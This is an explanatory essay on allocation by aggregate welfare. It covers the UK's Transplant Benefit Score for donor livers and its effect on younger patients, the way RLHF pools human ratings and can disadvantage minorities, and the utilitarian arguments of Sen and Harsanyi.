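The United Kingdom has ranked patients for donor livers by predicted benefit since March 2018. The ranking matters because there are too few livers. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, had 781 people on its waiting list for livers on March 31, 2025. About 70% of people who join the list for a non-emergency transplant of a liver alone receive one within two years.

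NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the scheme's aims as gaining more years of life from the livers available and reducing the number of people who die waiting. Both are totals, so the scheme is a rare case of a working public system that openly maximizes an aggregate and has no profit motive.

### From donor to patient

Before 2018, transplant centers had first claim on livers from their own region, and each center chose among its patients by estimated need. A working group set up in November 2013 compared several alternatives, looking for the one with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins it. A year later, the group recommended ranking patients by benefit.

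NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) contains the current rules, which apply mainly to donors whose brain stem has died. Patients who need an emergency transplant come first, followed by a few other groups, such as children with a rare liver tumor and people who need several organs. Surgeons also split suitable livers so that a child or small adult can have the smaller part.

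If the liver is still available, a computer makes a random draw. Nine times out of ten, the liver goes to the main list, for people with chronic liver disease or hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver. Otherwise it goes to a list for people who need a transplant for less common reasons, where the person who has waited longest comes first.

Only the main list uses the Transplant Benefit Score. The computer calculates a score for everyone who has a suitable blood group and whose weight is within 20 kg of the donor's. The score uses 16 facts about the patient, including age, type of disease and blood test results, and six about the donor, such as age and diabetes. The patient with the highest score gets the offer, and the hospital has 45 minutes to respond. If it declines, the offer passes to the next patient.

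### How the score works

The score combines two predictions. The first is how long the patient would live without a transplant, which the scheme treats as a measure of need. The second is how long the patient would live with this particular liver, which it calls utility. Both count only the next five years:

score = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant

The highest possible score is 1,826, the number of days in five years. It would go to someone who would die today without the liver and is certain to live for five years with it.

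Both predictions come from Cox regression, a statistical method dating from 1972, rather than from a modern AI system. The formula changes only when statisticians change it, not automatically with each new patient.

The method starts with a curve that gives the share of typical patients still alive after each day. It raises that share to a power that depends on the individual patient's characteristics. If 80% of typical patients would be alive after a year, and a patient's age and test results double the risk, that patient's chance of surviving the year is 0.8², or 64%. Adding up the patient's chances for every day of the five years gives the expected number of days alive.

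### What a five-year limit leaves out

Suppose Nia is 30 and Walter is 65. Without a transplant, Nia would live three years and Walter one. With the liver now on offer, Nia would live 30 years and Walter 12. The choice depends on how many of those years count:

| Years counted | Nia's gain | Walter's gain | Who gets the liver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 4 | Walter |
| 10 | 7 | 9 | Walter |
| 14 | 11 | 11 | Tie |
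| 20 | 17 | 11 | Nia |
| All | 27 | 11 | Nia |

With a five-year limit, both patients would survive the whole period if they got the liver, so the score depends only on who would die sooner without it. A rule intended to maximize years of life now works much like one that treats the sickest first, and 25 of Nia's 30 years have no effect on the result.

The five-year limit also hides a conflict between the scheme's two aims. The liver would prevent the more urgent death if it went to Walter but produce more years of life if it went to Nia. If the score counted all the years, the people who run the scheme would have to choose between those aims.

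A better argument for choosing Walter is that Nia can wait. The score compares having this liver with never having a transplant, but Nia's real alternative is to stay on the list. Suppose another suitable liver might arrive in two years, by which time Walter would be dead without this one, and Nia would still live 30 years with it. If Nia gets the first liver, they live 31 more years in total. Giving the first liver to Walter raises the total to 44 years if a second one arrives for Nia, but lowers it to 15 if it doesn't. Choosing Walter therefore gives the larger expected total if Nia's chance of a later liver is above 55%.

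The average patient's chance, about 70% within two years, is above that level. So if Nia's chance were average, even someone who counted every year of both lives could give the first liver to Walter. But Nia will have to compete under the same rule with each new patient like Walter who joins the list, which may push Nia's chance well below average.

Giving priority to the worse off does not settle the choice, because it is unclear whether Walter or Nia is worse off. Walter has less time left without the liver, and adding up the logarithms of their remaining years narrowly favors giving it to Walter. But without the liver, Nia would die at 33 and Walter at 66. If we compare whole lives, Nia is much worse off, and both maximin and the plain sum favor Nia.

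### Deaths and survival since 2018

Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe how they built the two survival models from national records and tested the idea on a separate group of past patients. They simulated who would have received each liver under three rules: need alone, utility alone, and benefit (the difference between having the liver and not having it). *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, a review of transplant policy, reports that simulations of this kind showed that the benefit rule would reduce deaths on the list and produce the most years of life.

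No record can show how long someone would have lived with a liver that went to another person, so a simulation has to predict it. If the models are wrong about a group of patients, the simulation can be wrong about them too. The results after 2018 are therefore better evidence. Allen and colleagues report that fewer patients died waiting, and that survival after a transplant did not get worse.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* follows the scheme up to September 2025. It groups adults on the non-emergency list by the year they joined:

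| Died, or left the list because their condition worsened | Before the scheme | Under the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Within one year of joining | 10% to 11% | 6% to 12% |
| Within two years of joining | 12% to 14% | 9% to 14% |

The early improvement under the scheme has not held in every year. The best year was much better than any year before the scheme, but the worst was slightly worse. Comparing years cannot isolate the effect of the score, because the pandemic disrupted transplants in 2020 and 2021 and the supply of livers varies.

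Survival at 90 days and one year after a transplant did not change significantly. This is reassuring, because giving livers to older or sicker people might have worsened it. But one-year survival is a poor guide to years of life gained. If livers moved from 35-year-olds to 65-year-olds, one-year survival might hardly change, while the years of life gained could fall a great deal.

The score is also used less often than its prominence suggests. In its first seven and a half years, named patients on the main list received 2,389 livers through it, about 36% of the 6,623 liver transplants in total. (The 2,389 figure omits a few months of 2020, when hospitals could give livers to any urgent patient.) Most of the other livers went to emergency patients, children, or patients whom hospitals chose themselves.

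### The younger patients who lost priority

After the scheme began, a larger share of livers went to older patients and a smaller share to younger ones. Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024) investigated why in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*. To calculate the scores that people of different ages would get, they combined representative synthetic data with the records of 1,808 patients with chronic liver disease. The Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh had assessed these patients between 2002 and 2023, and all were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list.

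To compare people who were equally ill, they used UKELD, a British measure of how severe liver disease is, based on blood tests. A patient normally needs a UKELD of at least 49 to join the list. The figures are medians, so the rows do not subtract exactly:

| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
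| Predicted days alive without one | 861 | 263 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The older group scored nearly twice as high as the younger group with equally severe disease. Almost all of the difference comes from predicted survival without a transplant, which was 598 days shorter for older patients. Their predicted survival with a transplant was only 26 days longer, possibly because surgeons accept older people only if they are otherwise fit.

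Some older patients could score high enough to probably receive an offer even with a UKELD below 49, which indicates disease too mild to qualify for the list, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. Attia and colleagues also checked the rules in the United States and Eurotransplant, which allocates organs across several European countries, and found that neither gave priority by age.

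Their study shows how the formula treats age but does not show how long any particular person waited. According to the website agediscrimination.info, younger patients wait an average of 156 days longer than those over 60. That gap alone does not show that the younger patients should have come first, since some people can wait more safely than others.

Waiting for a transplant can seriously harm patients even if they survive. Primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a disease that scars the bile ducts, is typically diagnosed in people's twenties or thirties, when many are starting families or careers. Patients have told the charity PSC Support that their time on the list was "years lost" or "just existing". The score counts each such day as a full day alive without a transplant, which lowers their priority.

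NHS Blood and Transplant defends the scheme by arguing that it has to make hard choices to save as many lives as possible. Attia and colleagues themselves note that death rates have become equal across age groups under the scheme and that fewer patients die soon after joining the list. The rates were therefore unequal before, and the shift of livers toward older patients suggests that older patients had been dying more often. Younger patients lost priority compared with the old system, but if the baseline is an equal chance of survival for everyone on the list, the priority they lost was an advantage over older patients.

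### Livers outside the score

Younger patients have another route to a transplant. When a donor dies because the heart has stopped, the local transplant center gets the first offer of the liver and can choose among its own patients. PSC Support's *NLOS: Our Response to the Review* (2025) calls these livers a lifeline for some people with PSC, because doctors can use them to make up for low scores.

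A liver from a donor whose heart has stopped is about twice as likely to fail as one from a donor whose brain stem has died. A younger patient who gets one avoids a longer wait by accepting a greater risk, and waiting times do not reflect that risk. Doctors who give these livers to younger patients partly offset the score's effects, which makes those effects harder to measure. Transplants from donors whose hearts had stopped rose 17.2% in 2024/25, while transplants from donors whose brain stems had died fell 4.4%.

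### Wrong objective or wrong prediction

An algorithm can harm people because it predicts badly or because it predicts well but optimizes the wrong objective. One way to separate these causes is to imagine that the model predicted exactly how long each patient would live with and without each liver. Any remaining harm would come from the objective.

Better data would not help Nia, because all the numbers in that example are correct by assumption and Walter still gets the liver when only five years count. It also would not help PSC patients whose symptoms are severe but who are unlikely to die soon, because the score counts days alive and gives no weight to how people feel.

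The five-year limit may by itself reverse the ranking of the two age groups in Edinburgh. Their median scores differ by 611 days, or about 20 months. If a typical younger patient gains at least 20 months more than a typical older one after the fifth year, the younger patient gains more over a lifetime. That seems likely if the patients are 40 and 65. However, some younger patients would live beyond five years without a transplant, which reduces their gain.

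Other harms look more like prediction errors. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues argue that some younger patients seem unable to get a liver however ill they are. A five-year limit alone cannot produce that result. If Nia were a week from death without a transplant, her gain from one would be close to the five-year maximum. A dying young patient can get a low score only if the model greatly overestimates how long the patient would live without a transplant, or greatly underestimates how long they would live with one.

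Waiting-list records could easily lead to the first kind of error. Suppose ten young patients would all die within a year without a transplant, and eight of them receive one in time. The records then show only two deaths on the waiting list. Survival models usually assume that the eight who left the list had the same outlook as similar patients who stayed. If doctors chose those eight because they were getting worse in ways the records do not capture, the model will overestimate how long young patients would live without a transplant. Attia and colleagues warn that biases in the waiting-list data and limited follow-up may make the predictions inaccurate.

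Prediction error probably doesn't explain the whole age gap. If it did, a 65-year-old and a 40-year-old with the same UKELD would live about equally long without a transplant. The higher death rate among older patients before the scheme suggests otherwise, unless it arose only because they received fewer livers. The gap most likely has a mix of causes: older patients die sooner without a transplant, the model may exaggerate the difference, and the five-year limit removes the main reason to favor the young.

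A patient with liver cancer can have a small tumor and a liver that still works well, so blood tests suggest little danger. But if the tumor grows too far, a transplant may no longer be possible. The scheme therefore uses separate models for these patients that also include the size and number of tumors, a blood marker called AFP, and whether the patient has hepatitis C. A model trained on deaths may miss the risk that a patient becomes too ill for a transplant, which can be as bad as dying on the waiting list.

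The mix of patients appears to have changed. The types of disease among people who received livers from brain-dead donors differed significantly between periods, and cancer's share of new adult registrations on the non-emergency list fell from 20% in 2017/18 to 17% in 2024/25. Neither change shows that the score treated cancer patients unfairly. Doctors decide whom to register before anyone calculates a score, and the number of people with treatable tumors can also change.

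### Changes to the formula

NHS Blood and Transplant has altered the score since 2018, once by accident. In September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes introduced an untested change into the liver scheme, which affected how many patients appeared in the rankings. Staff removed the change after eight days.

On October 4, 2022, statisticians updated the survival curves and the effects of each characteristic. An update like this can correct predictions for every group, including cancer patients, but it doesn't change the score's objective, which would exclude survival beyond five years even if the new estimates were perfect.

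The next change, on May 23, 2023, set the effect of being in hospital to zero in the models for patients without cancer. NHS Blood and Transplant made it after discussions with the committee that monitors the scheme, even though being in hospital was a statistically significant predictor of survival in those models. A characteristic can help a model predict survival and still be a poor basis for priority. For example, whether a patient waits in hospital or at home can depend on a doctor's decision or on whether a bed is available.

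### The review of 2025

In 2025, while the scheme was under formal review, a group of charities submitted PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025). They asked for a review of the weight given to age, independent checks of the formula, a clearer public explanation of how it works, and a role for quality of life in deciding who gets the next liver. The first three requests could be met without giving up the goal of maximizing life-years, but the fourth would change that goal.

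The review committee presented draft recommendations to patients and the public on September 23, 2025. Six days later, PSC Support published its response to the draft, which recommended:

- a score based on need, including quality of life and clinical factors that UKELD leaves out
- no use of age as an unadjusted variable
- a single system for cancer and the less common conditions, with extra points for some diagnoses
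- an appeals process, and a tool for calculating scores

The Edinburgh figures suggest that how the score treats age matters more than whether it ranks people by benefit or by need. If the new score dropped utility and used only the current prediction of survival without a transplant, the typical older patient, with a predicted 263 days, would still rank well ahead of the typical younger one, with 861. If it instead used UKELD, which does not include age, both would score 56.

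If older patients die sooner than younger ones at the same UKELD, removing age would also mean that some who would get a liver today would die waiting. The gap in death rates that the scheme closed could open again. Someone who wants to maximize lifetime life-years or give priority to people who have had fewer years of life might accept that, but someone who wants to minimize deaths on the list would not.

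A score based only on blood tests would also disadvantage cancer patients, whose livers may still work well. This is one reason to add points for certain diagnoses, but someone must then decide how many points to give for a growing tumor compared with, say, years of severe itching. PSC Support agrees with the committee that doctors lack well-tested ways to measure quality of life for this purpose. An appeals process could catch errors in individual cases, though each successful appeal moves someone else down the list.

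Patients may also have to wait for any improvement. According to PSC Support, NHS Blood and Transplant has gone more than five years without making some agreed changes to the scheme. The charity wants those changes made before or alongside the redesign. It also wants hospitals to keep control of livers from donors whose hearts have stopped until the new system is proven not to disadvantage any group.

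The November *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (NHS Blood and Transplant, 2025) reports that the organization's statisticians have begun to examine what the recommendations would do. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that Doug Thorburn and the review committee had finished their work, and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation of the new score. Mumford heads the organization's transplant statistics, and Rowe, one of Attia's co-authors, helped document the old score's effect on younger patients.

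Manas did not give a date for the new score, and NHS Blood and Transplant does not appear to have announced a replacement in 2026.

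## Training language models on pooled human ratings

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude also have to serve people who want different things. Designers wrote down the liver score's objective, but a chatbot's objective comes partly from a separate model, which developers fit to people's choices between pairs of answers. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### From choices to a score

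A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score. They usually assume that a rater picks A over B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where a and b are the values of the two answers to that rater. This is the Bradley-Terry model, and it has the same S-shaped curve as the demand model for ZipRecruiter. If the two answers are worth the same, the rater picks A half the time. A gap of 2 in A's favor raises this to 88%, and a gap of 5 to 99.3%. Fitting works backwards from the choices: if A wins 88 comparisons out of 100, its score ends up about 2 higher than B's.

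Developers then train the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. A popular shortcut called direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that DPO leads to the same result in the paper's setting.

The formula describes one person with one set of values, but developers usually fit it to the pooled choices of many raters. Gölz and colleagues call the person the fitted scores describe a "mythical user".

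### A minority with more at stake

Suppose 60% of raters value answer A over B by 2, and 40% value B over A by 5. We can set the value of each person's less-liked answer to zero:

| | Value of A | Value of B | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (60%) | 2 | 0 | 88.1% |
| Minority (40%) | 0 | 5 | 0.7% |
| Average | 1.2 | 2.0 | 53.1% |

A wins 53% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it 0.12 higher than B, although the average person is 0.8 better off with B. Training then magnifies the gap. If the original model gives each answer half the time and the penalty has a weight of 0.05, the trained model gives A 92% of the time. With a weaker penalty, it gives A nearly always, and average welfare is 1.2 instead of the 2.0 that B would give.

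Pooling therefore fails the utilitarian test here, and the minority is worse off. This happens because the S-curve is flat at its end. A minority rater already picks B 99.3% of the time, so a stronger preference would hardly change the data. Even if B were worth 500 to the minority, A would still win 52.8% of comparisons. The curve is nearly straight in the middle, so if all the stakes were a tenth as large, A would win only 48% and B would correctly come first.

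Raters can also distort the result by exaggerating. If the majority picked A every time, instead of 88% of the time, A's share would rise from 53% to 60%. The minority can exaggerate very little in response.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a similar hypothetical case. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on ratings from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. The high-income customers find information about Pell Grants, a form of federal aid for low-income students, slightly annoying. The chatbot learns to leave it out, and the students who need it may not find out how to pay for college.

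### Ranking by Borda count

An answer's Borda count, a measure from voting theory, is its average chance of winning against the other answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there are more than two answers and developers choose the pairs uniformly at random, a reward model fitted to enough pooled choices ranks the answers by Borda count.

This makes the ranking of two answers depend on the other answers in the data. Suppose we add answer C, which is nobody's favorite. The majority likes C 3 units less than B, and the minority likes it 2 units less than B but 3 units more than A. A beats C 61% of the time and B beats C 92% of the time, so the Borda counts are 57% for A and 70% for B. The reward model now puts B first, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. If C rarely appears in the comparisons, A comes first again.

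The third answer happened to help the minority here, but it can also do harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling can rank two answers in the wrong order even when most choices between any two answers favor the one with the higher average value.

They also prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from anonymous comparisons, no matter how many comparisons it has. In the example, a developer who knew which group each rater belonged to could do better, because choosing A 88% of the time implies a gap of 2 and choosing it 0.7% of the time implies a gap of 5. But this treats consistency as a measure of how much people care, and someone may pick the correctly spelled answer every time yet gain very little from it.

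A more modest remedy is to measure the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that give each answer a range of scores instead of one. They tested this on comparisons collected by Anthropic, which had asked raters to choose the more helpful answer in half of them and the less harmful answer in the other half. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25% of prompts designed to trick chatbots. That fell to 13% with one version of their model when they compared answers by the bottom of each range. Its accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to harmless prompts was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model.

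### How much welfare pooling can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the welfare loss by a method's *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average welfare to the average welfare the method delivers. In the example above, the ratio is 2.0 / 1.2, or 1.67.

They put all values between 0 and 1 and multiply the gaps by a number β before applying the S-curve. A high β means that people choose consistently even when little is at stake. The example corresponds to a β of 5. If each rater makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

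(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many possible answers.

An example with β = 5 and a hundred answers shows where the limit comes from. One answer has a value of 1 for 10% of people and 0 for everyone else. Each of the other 99 has a value of 0 for that 10% and 0.044 for everyone else. Raters overall then choose each answer in any pair 50% of the time, so the data can't identify the first answer, even though it produces about 2.5 times as much welfare as any other.

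An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit exactly. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons. Ordinary pooling has a weaker guarantee, even with no penalty for drifting from the original model:

| β | Nash learning | Pooling, upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.00 |

Pooling may never do as badly as its upper bound, but for large β its worst case is at least about twice that of Nash learning. When the penalty keeps the model close to the original, pooling's worst case grows exponentially with β. This can happen if raters mostly see comparisons with an answer that the original model almost never gives. The reward model then fits those comparisons well but can rank the remaining answers, which the trained model has to choose between, in the wrong order.

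These are worst-case results, so they don't measure how much welfare real chatbots lose. A better guarantee also doesn't help the minority in the two-answer example, where Nash learning still picks A because A wins 53% of comparisons.

### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply maximin to groups of raters. Their method starts by guessing which raters belong together and fits a reward model to each group. It then reassigns raters to the groups whose models best predict their choices, and repeats these steps. Finally, it trains the language model to maximize

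(average reward of the worst-off group) − (penalty for drifting from the original model)

They tested this on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and on Tulu 2, which has 7 billion parameters. Win rates averaged more than 16% higher than with ordinary RLHF, and more than 33% higher for minority groups, with no reported loss for the majority. But the researchers defined the conflicting preferences themselves, so the experiments don't show how often real groups could gain without making others worse off.

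When two groups want opposite things, somebody has to give something up. In the two-answer example, the possible rules lead to:

| Rule | How often the model gives A | Majority | Minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling, always the top-scoring answer | 100% | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.20 |
| Pooling, answers in proportion to wins | 53% | 1.06 | 2.34 | 1.58 |
| Copy a random rater's favorite | 60% | 1.20 | 2.00 | 1.52 |
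| Flip a coin | 50% | 1.00 | 2.50 | 1.60 |
| Maximin | 71% | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Largest total | 0% | 0.00 | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| Each group gets its own answer | | 2.00 | 5.00 | 3.20 |

Maximin leaves each member of the majority 0.57 worse off than always giving A would, but it leaves each member of the minority 1.43 better off and raises the average. Always giving B would produce the largest total but leave the majority with nothing, so the majority does better under maximin than under that policy.

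The maximin result also depends on where we set zero, as the Atkinson function's rankings did for Rosa, Sam and Tess. If we measure each group's welfare as a gain over a coin flip, the coin flip becomes the maximin choice, because any other mix puts one group below zero. Comparisons measure only the gap between two answers, so we cannot use them to determine which zero is right. The next section describes studies in which researchers asked people which principle they want an AI to follow.

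Most of these rules mix the two answers at random. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) studies a related problem, in which an algorithm shortlists options and a person picks one. In its model, the algorithm that maximizes total welfare never uses randomness, but some randomness can be necessary to make everyone better off than they would be choosing alone.

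### Who gains and loses in real data

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these rules using real people's choices about donor kidneys, food donations, trolley problems (whom a car should spare in a crash) and chatbot answers. The chatbot data come from Community Alignment, a public dataset, and cover 2,387 people who each made at least 20 comparisons.

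They fit a separate set of preferences to each person and measure welfare as the gain over a coin flip. Their version of pooling gives each answer in proportion to its predicted wins, like the second row of the table above. On the chatbot data, pooling, the rule that copies a random rater, and the rule with the largest total each leave some people worse off than a coin flip would.

A welfare floor keeps everyone above a set minimum by giving more weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. The highest floor that everyone can meet at once gives maximin. Average welfare falls as the floor rises, and a small number of people account for the drop. If one of them left the data, everyone else would gain.

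The majority has a stronger complaint here than in the two-group example, because a person with very unusual preferences can hold back thousands of others, and a strict floor doesn't limit how much the others may lose. Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a softer rule that lets a person fall below a baseline if society's gain is large enough relative to that person's loss.

Copying a random rater has one advantage over the other rules, which is that nobody can gain by lying about their preferences. Pooling gives the same result if raters never choose inconsistently and each rater has the same weight on every question. The welfare lost compared with the largest total depends on how much people disagree:

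| Choices about | Average share on the majority's side | Welfare lost by copying a random rater |
|---|---|---|
| Donor kidneys | 83% | 15.7% |
| Chatbot answers | 80% | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 76% | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 71% | 41.8% |

In theory the loss has no upper limit. In the example with A and B, copying a random rater is worse than flipping a coin. But Wojtowicz and colleagues find that in their four datasets, it is not generally the case that a few people care a great deal while most mildly want the opposite. So the 60–40 example shows how pooling can go wrong, but it probably exaggerates the usual loss.

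Some of the individual results are shaky. The fitted preferences correctly predicted 74.5% of the same people's new choices about chatbot answers but only 60.1% of those about trolley problems, where random guessing would get 50%. The welfare figures are also calculated from these fitted preferences, not measured on language models trained under each rule.

### Choosing whose ratings to collect

Human ratings are expensive, so developers often let a language model predict what people would choose. The predictions are more accurate for some people than for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines whose predicted choices a developer should replace with real ones when it can't afford to replace them all.

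A person's score measures how well the training data represent them. It equals 100% minus their average error. If a model predicts a 70% chance that someone prefers an answer and the person does prefer it, the error is 0.3², or 0.09. A real rating has no error.

The method estimates where the predictions are wrong by comparing them with those of three stronger models. It then chooses to buy the ratings that add most to a social welfare function, which is the Atkinson function with 0.5 added to every score. The developer can also give a chosen group extra weight.

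A developer who maximizes the average score may spend the whole budget on ratings from one group and none on another, even if the first group's ratings correct only slightly larger errors. Ding and colleagues prove that if the budget is large enough to give every group a minimum average score, a best allocation under some set of group weights will do so, but the developer still has to find those weights.

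Most of their tests use invented people with synthetic preferences. The table shows one of the collections, named Africa, with real ratings for a fifth of the comparisons. The chosen group is a random tenth of the people:

| | Everyone | Worst-represented tenth | Chosen group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real ratings | 81.9% | 77.1% | 81.0% |
| Ratings bought at random | 85.5% | 81.8% | 84.9% |
| Equal weights, g = 0 | 90.4% | 87.5% | 90.4% |
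| Double weight for chosen group, g = 6 | 90.2% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

Across the four main collections, the last setting raised the chosen group's score by 3.7 to 4.1 points and lowered the overall average by 0.1 to 0.2. People outside the group lost about 0.6 points on average. The worst-represented people usually lost a little too, because the chosen group had not been especially badly represented.

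Setting g to 6 has little effect here, even though it sounds like a strong priority for the worst represented. The scores are close together and the method adds 0.5 to each, so a person at 77% gets only about 1.25 times the weight of a person at 82%. With equal group weights, raising g from 0 to 6 improved the lowest scores by at most 0.3 points.

The differences shrank further when Ding and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on the data and tested how well it predicted preferences in new comparisons. In the two collections where they tried four different settings, no measure varied by more than 0.13 points between settings. Buying ratings with their method instead of at random improved the results by at least 0.37 points. For the trained model, finding the wrong predictions therefore mattered more than deciding whose errors to fix first.

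Predicting what someone prefers is also different from giving them a good answer. In a small test, 13 people ranked answers by how well they suited the invented people. They ranked the model trained with this method above the one trained on randomly chosen ratings, but they were judging for others rather than themselves.

### Different answers for different groups

A chatbot that can tell its users apart doesn't have to choose between A and B. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) develops a method that learns from one comparison per person and can give each group its own mix of answers. The groups can overlap, so the same person might count as young, a parent and a coffee expert.

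Their guarantee covers every group at once. As the data grow, each group's distortion falls to or below the limit that Gölz and colleagues proved for the whole population. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favorite and the model is allowed to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1, which means the group loses almost nothing.

They tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, and on ratings of six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. A language model playing different characters produced the second set of ratings. The table gives the distortion for the worst-served group, compared with the best single mix for that group:

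| | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| No training, every option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| Nash learning, one mix for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Their method, one mix for everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Their method, mixes differ by group | 1.08 | 1.07 |

For coffee, both methods that learned a single mix raised average welfare but left several groups worse off than handing out coffees at random would have. Letting the mixes differ gave the lowest distortion in every group tested, so it did not make the majority worse off.

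Personalization avoids the conflict only if the relevant groups are known in advance and the system can identify their members. A chatbot can't tailor advice about Pell Grants to a student's family income without that information, which many students would rather not reveal. Someone whose tastes differ from those of their groups can still get the wrong answer. Some decisions also can't differ by user. If a hospital uses a model to rank patients for a kidney, the same ranking applies to all of them, whatever each prefers.

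### Whose ratings laboratories use

Choosing the raters already sets welfare weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that pooling gives people influence according to how often they appear in the data, so people who never appear have no influence.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that about 40 contractors labeled the data for OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A group that makes up 1% of users will often have no members among 40 raters.

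Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless answers, which Siththaranjan and colleagues used, records the chosen answer but not who chose it, so nobody can use it to work out which raters lost when Anthropic pooled their choices. The Community Alignment dataset links each choice to one of more than 3,000 raters in five countries, so Wojtowicz and colleagues could calculate each person's gain or loss. To find out whose ratings shaped a particular commercial chatbot, an outside researcher would need the developer's own comparisons rather than a public research dataset, with an anonymous code for each rater and enough choices per person to estimate what that person wants.

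## Total welfare, priority to the worse off, or freedom from envy

Suppose a city has $10,000 a year to divide between Rosa and Tess. Tess has a disability, and any amount of money gives her half as much welfare as it would give Rosa: x thousand dollars are worth 2√x units to Rosa and √x to Tess. The main criteria then divide the money very differently:

| Rule | Money for Rosa | Money for Tess | Rosa's welfare | Tess's welfare | Total |
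|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | $8,000 | $2,000 | 5.66 | 1.41 | 7.07 |
| Envy-free | $5,000 | $5,000 | 4.47 | 2.24 | 6.71 |
| Prioritarian, g = 1 | $5,000 | $5,000 | 4.47 | 2.24 | 6.71 |
| Prioritarian, g = 3 | $3,333 | $6,667 | 3.65 | 2.58 | 6.23 |
| Maximin | $2,000 | $8,000 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 5.66 |

The economist Amartya Sen used a case like this against utilitarianism in 1973. Utilitarians often defend equality by saying that an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. That defense works when people get similar welfare from the same money. Here they don't, and maximizing total welfare means giving four times as much to the person who was already better off.

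### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

Bentham told his readers to add up everyone's happiness but did not say why adding was the right thing to do, as Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The economist John Harsanyi supplied an argument in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). It starts from how people should deal with risk. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, set out the premises in a slightly strengthened form:

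- What is good for each person under risk follows expected utility theory, which values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results.
- What is morally good under risk follows the same theory.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good morally, and if it is also better for somebody, it is morally better. This premise is known as ex-ante Pareto, because it judges gambles before anyone knows the result.

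From these premises it follows that the moral value of an outcome is a sum of individual utilities.

Two coin flips show why. Suppose Rosa and Tess each care only about whether they get a grant themselves. In the first flip, heads gives both of them a grant and tails gives neither one. In the second, heads gives a grant only to Rosa and tails only to Tess. Each woman has an even chance in both flips, so by the third premise the flips are equally good. By the second premise, the value of a flip is the average of its two outcomes. If we set the value of nobody getting a grant to zero, then

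½ V(both) = ½ V(only Rosa) + ½ V(only Tess)

and doubling both sides gives the sum.

In the same example, the first flip always leaves the two women equal, while the second always leaves one with a grant and the other without. Someone who thinks inequality is bad may prefer the first flip, even though neither woman has a reason to. Matthew Adler and several other philosophers and economists therefore reject the third premise for gambles but keep it for outcomes that are certain.

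Peter Diamond attacked the second premise in 1967. If there is only one grant and the women have equal claims, giving it to Rosa is as good as giving it to Tess. Expected utility theory then implies that tossing a coin to decide is no better than giving Rosa the grant outright. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Tess a chance.

### What the theorem does not prove

Even with all three premises, the theorem allows one person's utility to count three times as much as another's. Harsanyi's 1955 version, which used a weaker form of the third premise, also allowed negative weights. To get equal weights, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare.

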